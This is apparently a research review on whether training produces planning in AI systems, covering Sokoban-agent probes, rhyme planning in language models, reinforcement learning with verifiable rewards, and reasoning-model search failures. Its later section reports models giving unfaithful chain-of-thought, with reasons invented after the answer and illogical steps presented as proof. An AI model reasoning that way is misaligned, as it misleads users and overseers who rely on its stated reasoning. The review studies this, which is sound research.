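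For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random weights of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the box intervention succeeded only 56.2% of the time.

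Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves in much harder levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in only 49.3% of cases, partly because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Once they stopped interfering with a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

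Their other probes show why prediction isn't enough. One probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would push next, scoring 74 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But using it to intervene changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases, or 15.1% on the more generous count.

### How one plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular weights. The network has separate maps of the board, called path channels, for different directions. A high value at a square on the "right" map means that a box there will go right. Repeatedly erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

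In one of their examples, a box can reach its target in two equally good ways, by going down and then right or by going right and then down. The plan develops like this:

1. The network detects the box and the target and marks short pieces of route beside them. Both "down" and "right" become active on the box's square, at about the same strength.
2. The pieces grow by a square or so at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. One set of weights continues a route in a straight line, and a weaker set allows it to turn. Walls and targets produce negative values, which stop a route from running through them.
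3. The two directions on the box's square suppress each other. The weights slightly favour "down", so "down" gains strength and "right" fades. This happens during the agent's second step.
4. The choice spreads along the rest of the route, and the path that goes down first becomes the plan.

The researchers then deleted the weights through which the two directions suppress each other. Both routes stayed active, as their account predicts.

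The same mechanism can revise a plan. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative value spreads from the obstacle back towards the box and erases the route along the way, so another route can replace it. Bush and colleagues saw such revisions in their probes' arrows. In one level, the agent first planned the obvious route for a box, then dropped it because it was blocked and formed a longer one. In another, it changed the target it had planned for a box.

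Bush and colleagues compare the process to a two-way search that extends many routes in parallel. It consists entirely of local rules, such as "if a route goes right here, continue it to the right". The Sokoban network plans by repeatedly applying these simple rules to an internal representation of the future, so a planner can be built from the same kind of rules as a heuristic.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

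The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues presents the agent as a working example of the internal optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In an earlier paper, the team had found a plan that drove the agent's behaviour but no sign that the network compared the values of several plans, and had concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in that sense. The competition between routes provides some of the missing evidence.

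The agent's comparison of routes is crude, though. Training penalizes the agent for every step, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. Short routes usually win because they connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The agent meets the definition of a consequentialist planner because it represents where pushes will lead and selects a route that reaches a target, but it has no accurate estimate of how many steps each route would take.

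Its planning also has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it had to think. When they later multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. So the method could handle longer routes, but training had tuned it for small boards.

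Judged by the third test, the agent is clearly not a pure heuristic system. Both it and Leela fit the description of a planner with uneven judgement quite well, though their judgement fails in different situations.

### What Sokoban implies for outcome reward

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, without seeing a planner's moves, so it is more direct evidence than Leela about whether training on results favours planners. It shows that model-free training can produce a planner. It also bears on the worry that gradient descent might never reach a planner because a partly developed one is useless. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the agent throughout early training and found that the copies with more readable plans also gained more from extra thinking time. A route only a few squares long is probably of some use in Sokoban, which would let training build the ability gradually.

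However, the reward also depended on individual moves. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target, and it lost 1 point for taking a box off and 0.1 for each step. The rewards for single boxes could help the agent learn before it was able to finish levels, but they could also encourage short-sighted play, since putting the first box away too early can make a level impossible to finish.

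Sokoban also suits this kind of network because what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, and the network is made of maps in which neighbouring squares exchange information. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. These results do not establish that KataGo's network plans, and the study of its activations on ring positions found no representation of future moves.

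### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The claim about outcome reward is comparative, since models that learn to predict text also prepare for future words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model writes a second line about hunger that ends in "rabbit". The researchers initially expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

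The researchers examined the model by training a second network to re-express its activations as features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time.

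"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may not always plan, or the method may miss some of its plans. The model also had further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what predictive pretraining alone would have produced.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, including base versions without instruction tuning. They changed the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to steer the model towards a different rhyme. They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models, down to those with a billion parameters, chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had already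 been leading up to the rhyme. The tuned versions generally rhymed better than the base versions, but the basic ability did not depend on tuning.

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) define planning more strictly. In their definition, a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words in between. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", that alone doesn't count as planning, because the model doesn't need "Austin" to write "is".

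Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models of different sizes. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "an", and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. The smallest always wrote "a". When writing couplets, the models often picked a rhyming word early, but even the largest seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

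This disagrees with Maar and colleagues, who call such planning universal. The two teams may partly have measured different things, since a model could favour words that lead towards an "-ight" sound without having selected "night". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activations changes it, and only the second kind would satisfy the third test.

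So predictive pretraining seems to produce some planning, at least over a few words. Taufeeque and colleagues could read a Sokoban plan much further ahead, about 50 steps, but the tasks are too different to show which kind of training favours planning more. Comparing the same model before and after further training would be fairer, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) does this on a small scale with Gemma-2-2B. That model improvised its rhymes, but on coding tasks the base version already did some planning and the instruction-tuned version planned more effectively. Instruction tuning can combine several methods, so the improvement may not have come from outcome reward.

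## What outcome reward adds to a pretrained language model (2025 to 2026)

Researchers can compare prediction and outcome reward directly in language models by testing the same model before and after training it with outcome reward. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task with tests. A checker scores each solution 1 or 0, and a policy-gradient update makes the model more likely to produce the correct ones.

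A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. To get a solution's weight, it subtracts the group's average reward from the solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

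### One attempt and many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it previously could not. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model, meaning the model before reward training, has a 5% chance of solving each one at every attempt. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Their average scores would be:

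| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared models trained by RLVR with their base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

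On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems from 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the score with 256 attempts fell. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

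The paper contrasts this with distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is a form of next-token prediction, so in this case prediction added more than reward did. But the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained on outcome reward.

Despite these results, the trained model can still be more useful than the base model, because someone who wants an answer from the base model has to know which of its 100 attempts is right. Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps and any error ruins it, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 0.1% to about 60%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR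 makes a model better at subtasks it can already solve, which lets it complete chains of reasoning that it could not complete before.

The results are also compatible with the claim that outcome reward selects for planners. If a base model sometimes guesses and sometimes works out consequences, and the second succeeds more often, outcome reward will make it more common. But the results challenge the expectation that reward would create a planner from a pretrained model that did no planning at all.

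### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found more surprising evidence that RLVR can bring out abilities a model already has. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on several kinds of reward, some of which had nothing to do with the right answer. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its gains were:

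| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each solution had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data was collected. On that test, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

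Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its reasoning but cannot run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers used code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even on random rewards, the share using code was about 90% or more. This increase can't explain the whole effect. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score by 11.5 points to 60.9%, which is about half the gain from random rewards.

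Random rewards can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, even though they should cancel out on average. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12 before the updates stop pushing it up. A token at 0.90 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back increases in rare choices more than in common ones.

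Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. To avoid contamination, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested models on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, and they took the models beyond what the base models could do. This counts against the strongest reading of Yue's results, though only for arithmetic.

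The reported gains may also depend on how researchers prompted the base model. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that even an irrelevant one can sometimes give it a high score before reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, since these are easy to add.

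Researchers still dispute why random rewards can improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything, and have seen gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper argues that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

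A higher benchmark score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. The evidence is much stronger when the problems are new, the gain appears in several model families, and random rewards do not produce it.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates the base models' scores. It proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

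Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, they found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. They then had another language model check the reasoning several times. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. They think Minerva was an exception because it includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the model had trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

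Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward based only on the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts average 0.3 above this and flawed ones 0.3 below, so the update makes sound reasoning more likely. This works only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, which they acknowledge may not always be true.

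Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some of the reasoning themselves, for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, excluding an ambiguous case, it had one for five of six. Lucky guesses therefore can't account for all of the base models' success. Their check was small. Wen's was much larger, but it covered only one trained model and relied on a language model that makes mistakes.

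### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. Wen and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had often trained on a single subject and ended before the models could explore much. But they acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

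NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar effort with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. In long runs, models often settle on a narrow set of answers and stop exploring. To prevent this, NVIDIA penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one. Average accuracy with one attempt rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

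These are large gains for a small model, but accuracy with one attempt can't show whether the original model would have solved the same problems with many attempts. The original model had already learned to reason through distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

Longer training doesn't always help. In Yue's run, the 256-attempt score fell as training went on, though the run used only 2,000 mathematics problems and so is a poor test of training on many subjects. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by arguing that a model's range can shrink in one stage of training and grow in another.

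### Learning to combine skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided contamination by using an artificial task in which a model predicts what a function does to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles the first letter, a model that knows both functions should be able to work out that g(f(abc)) is "ccba".

The model first learned the individual functions by next-token prediction. When Yuan and colleagues then rewarded it only for applying single functions, it became very good at those but could not combine them. Rewarding it for simple combinations taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

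This is unusually direct evidence for the comparative claim about outcome reward, because the starting model and the data were the same. The paper also argues that a base model catches up at high k only on tasks it already does fairly well on. Still, the model can solve g(f(x)) by applying f and then g. The task doesn't require it to compare the consequences of different actions, so success isn't evidence of a consequentialist planner.

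*OMEGA* (2025) supports the finding that rewards for single skills aren't enough. Models trained on two mathematical skills separately often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one of them, but usually failed when a problem needed both. Models still solved almost none of the problems that required a new strategy.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 1, 2, 3 and 8, two ways to make 24 are (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) and 2 × (8 + (3 + 1)). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced structures like the first expression before deeper, unbalanced ones, and were still unreliable on structures that nest to the right, like the second. These may be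 harder because they take more look-ahead, since a model writing from left to right has to commit to "2 ×" before it works out the rest.

### Planning as path-finding

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, suggests why reward might generalise better than imitation, and why it can also reduce variety. It treats planning as finding a route through a network of points. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each arrangement of the blocks is a point, and each legal move leads from one point to another. The model receives a start and a target and writes out the points along a route.

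The model first learns by supervised training to predict the next point in example routes. Wang, Shen and colleagues assume that its choice depends only on the current point and the target, which their experiments support. Under this assumption, they prove that the best solution copies the frequencies in the examples. If routes to target T went from J to K three times and from J to L once, the model gives K a probability of 75% and L 25%. If no example route to T passed through J, the training does nothing to determine what the model does there. Even if the examples include a route from J to K and another from K to T, supervised training does not teach the model to join them.

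With a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the valid routes the model has just produced. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from exploration, because the model sometimes finds valid routes missing from the training examples and learns from them. In experiments with a small transformer and a network of 100 points, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs of starts and targets, whereas more supervised training on the original examples reduced it.

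Exploration doesn't last, however. Suppose K and L are both on valid routes and each has a probability of 0.50. If the model picks K, the reward raises K's probability, perhaps to 0.55, which makes K more likely to be rewarded again. The reward is the same for both points, so nothing pushes the model back towards an even split. Eventually, by chance, one point becomes much more likely than the other, and the model seldom tries the less likely one. In the experiments, the model went on losing variety after reaching 100% accuracy on its training pairs, and ended up with one route for each. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall.

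This resembles the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, since a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from more attempts. But the theory doesn't carry over exactly to GRPO, which makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, so the drift should stop at that point. It could still happen on problems that the model sometimes fails, because GRPO gives different correct solutions the same weight.

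One remedy was to penalise the model for moving away from its original version, which preserved variety but limited accuracy. Another was Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It kept several routes available when it got feedback on each step, but its accuracy fell to almost zero with outcome reward alone.

Wang, Shen and colleagues call any system that writes valid routes a planner. Under this report's stricter definition, their model could be purely heuristic. A very large table that gives the next point for every pair of current point and target would also write valid routes, without representing any later point. Their theory helps explain how outcome reward can improve a model's results, but it doesn't show that the model learns to look ahead.

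### The dispute in 2026

Researchers have since tested skill composition in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems together so that a model needs the answer to one in order to solve the next. Models trained on chains of two problems were much better at chains of three than models that had done ordinary RLVR on separate problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR on chains of two |
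|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are average accuracy over eight attempts, so they don't show whether a base model would have solved the same chains with hundreds of attempts. They support Yuan's view that the choice of training task matters a lot. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

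*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less favourable result with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the supervised data included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement when the data included none, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan's findings. The results may differ because Yuan's model could already combine functions occasionally, which would have given the reward something to strengthen.

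Training with outcome reward depends heavily on how often a model succeeds by chance. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success in about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts at a problem. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, this falls to about 0.016%, too few for training to make much use of. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that standard RLVR gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

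By October 2026, there was fairly strong evidence that outcome reward makes language models more reliable and can extend a skill they already have to harder problems. The evidence was much weaker on whether reward can create a method that the base model never uses, partly because nobody can sample a model enough times to prove that it never uses a given method. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the cost of RLVR had limited most studies to models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger ones.

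## Shortcuts and inconsistency in language-model reasoning (2025 to 2026)

Unlike a Sokoban agent, whose plan is hidden in its activations, a reasoning model (a language model trained to think at length before answering) writes out much of its search as text. Anyone can therefore check whether it tries alternatives, follows a promising one to the end and notices dead ends. Several groups did this in 2025 and found habits that one wouldn't expect from a robust planner.

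Most of the models in these studies learned to produce long chains of thought either through training on outcome reward or by learning from the reasoning of a model trained that way. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these findings mainly show what such training had produced by 2025.

### Dropping a good idea

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how often reasoning models change their approach, mainly using two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They had another language model split each response into "thoughts" wherever the approach changed, often at a word like "alternatively". On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418% more often. In two conventional models, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

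A model that keeps changing its approach may be stuck, or it may be abandoning good ideas. To find out which, the researchers showed each thought and the correct answer to two other reasoning models and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that one of these models accepted with full confidence. In one example, the first of QwQ's 25 thoughts was on the right track after 411 tokens, but QwQ wrote about 7,270 more and finished with a guess.

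The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks because the judges sometimes accept wrong thoughts. In a test on thoughts known to be right or wrong, they accepted 18% of the wrong ones. At that rate, if their errors were independent, they would accept at least one wrong thought in 87% of responses that contained ten.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers lowered the logits of words that signal a change of approach by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This would reduce a probability of 50% to about 5%. It improved accuracy without any further training:

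| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500, hardest problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |

QwQ was evidently giving up on some ideas too early. In DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the penalty cut the number of switching words in responses from 13.8 to 5.7, but accuracy rose by only one point, so most of its mistakes must have had other causes. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea didn't help either.

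### Searching without a system

A model can follow each idea to the end and still miss the answer if it loses track of what it has tried. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call a search systematic if it reaches a solution using only legal, necessary steps. They argue that current reasoning models wander, and that this is harder to see on easy problems.

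Their argument uses a branching tree in which a solution lies at the end of d two-way choices. Suppose there are m solutions, and at each choice the model has a probability q of not overlooking a branch. They give its chance of finding at least one solution as

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With ten solutions and q at 0.95, the model succeeds more than 99.99% of the time at a depth d of 10, 92% at 30, and 39% at 60. Someone who tested it only on shallow problems would think it searched systematically. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which is a simplification because overlooking one branch can lose several at once.

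To look for wandering in practice, Lu and colleagues had models solve eight tasks with standard solution methods and write their steps in a fixed format that a program could check. In one task, the 24 Game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). In another run with the same numbers, a model alternated between two attempts about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Models also skipped parts of the search, went back to the wrong point after a dead end, and gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning.

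For a numerical comparison, the researchers asked six models to list every distinct order of a set of items that could include duplicates. The items A, A and B, for example, have three: AAB, ABA and BAA. All six, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orders as the total grew, and the smaller models got worse sooner.

Part of this decline may be due to limits on output length rather than the models' search method. Eight items with one duplicate pair have 20,160 orders, and listing them at eight tokens each would take more than 160,000 tokens. The three smallest models could write at most 32,768 tokens. The repeated attempts at a four-number puzzle are better evidence of poor searching because lack of space can't explain them, though the required format might have contributed.

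Systematic search is also defined more strictly than planning. KataGo's tree search leaves many branches unexplored and revisits others repeatedly, yet it is clearly planning. A wandering model can still compare the results of different steps and choose the best it has found, but it lacks a reliable record of what it has already explored. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because a chain of thought is a single line of text with no separate memory for branches.

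### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

The solution is a short procedure. Moving ten discs means moving the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the nine onto it. Each added disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

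The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the conventional model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, but on medium ones, long reasoning helped. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, though this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. The researchers saw this as a fundamental limitation of both kinds.

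A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the tests mistook failures to write out long answers for failures to reason. Models have limited space for output and seem to take this limit into account, so a model might have a correct method without writing out every move. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so an automatic grader would mark any answer to them as a failure. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and recommends accepting other forms of answer to separate understanding the method from carrying it out.

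Accuracy can collapse as a puzzle gets longer, even if the player's way of thinking stays the same. A player who makes the right move 99.9% of the time will complete a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, in about 88% of attempts. That falls to about 36% with ten discs and almost zero with fifteen.

These objections weaken the claim of a fundamental limit, but they don't affect the advantage of reasoning models on puzzles of medium difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd test of planning, because anyone who knows the procedure can follow it without comparing the results of different moves. Failing at 1,023 moves is therefore mainly evidence of unreliable execution. An agent that works on long tasks needs reliable execution, but it could save its progress or write a program to produce the moves.

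### Reasons that come after the answer

In all of these cases, the text is assumed to reflect how the model reached its answer. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which the answer seems to come first and the reasons afterwards.

Researchers asked yes-or-no questions in pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", for which exactly one answer should be yes. In one pair, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it still answered no in 126 of 200. The published example of this second answer gives a different reason, that "south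 of" means little for places on different continents.

They put 4,834 such pairs to each model, with ten attempts per question. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that type, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
3. The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this leaning.

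The share of unfaithful pairs varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking with up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled which way the causation runs. Different wording might make a model recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. But probes could partly read the leaning from a model's activations before it began to reason, which suggests that the model was already inclined towards an answer. The results also don't appear to be a fluke of sampling. When the team collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average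 of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified.

The same paper describes illogical shortcuts on hard mathematics problems. A model reaches the correct answer by a step that doesn't follow, presents the answer as proven, and classifies the step as illogical when asked about it separately. Outcome reward is a plausible cause, since it would give such a solution full marks, but confirming this would require comparing the same model before and after training.

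*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many more cases of unfaithful reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, including some in which the chain of thought left out important parts of the decision. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than others. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but that study tested only one kind of misleading hint. Qwen3-8B dates from 2025 and is far from the strongest model of its generation, so we can't infer from its failures how common the problem is in the leading models of late 2026. The evidence above on dropped ideas, wandering and long puzzles all comes from models released by early 2025.

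### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. The difference matters for AI safety because a system that competently pursued the wrong goal would presumably fail consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error was of each kind. Most of the team belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

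They used a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually calculate these by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues took one trained model and gave it the same task at least 30 times. They define incoherence as

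incoherence = (variance added up over all questions) / (error added up over all questions)

It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is. The revised version of the paper calls it "error-incoherence".

The simplest case is a single question with two options, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with squared error. A model that is wrong one time in five has an average score of 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which brings the total error to 0.20. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, or 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

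| How often the model is wrong | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| One time in five | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

On a question like this, incoherence equals one minus the error rate, so a model becomes more "incoherent" as it becomes more accurate, even though most people would call it more consistent.

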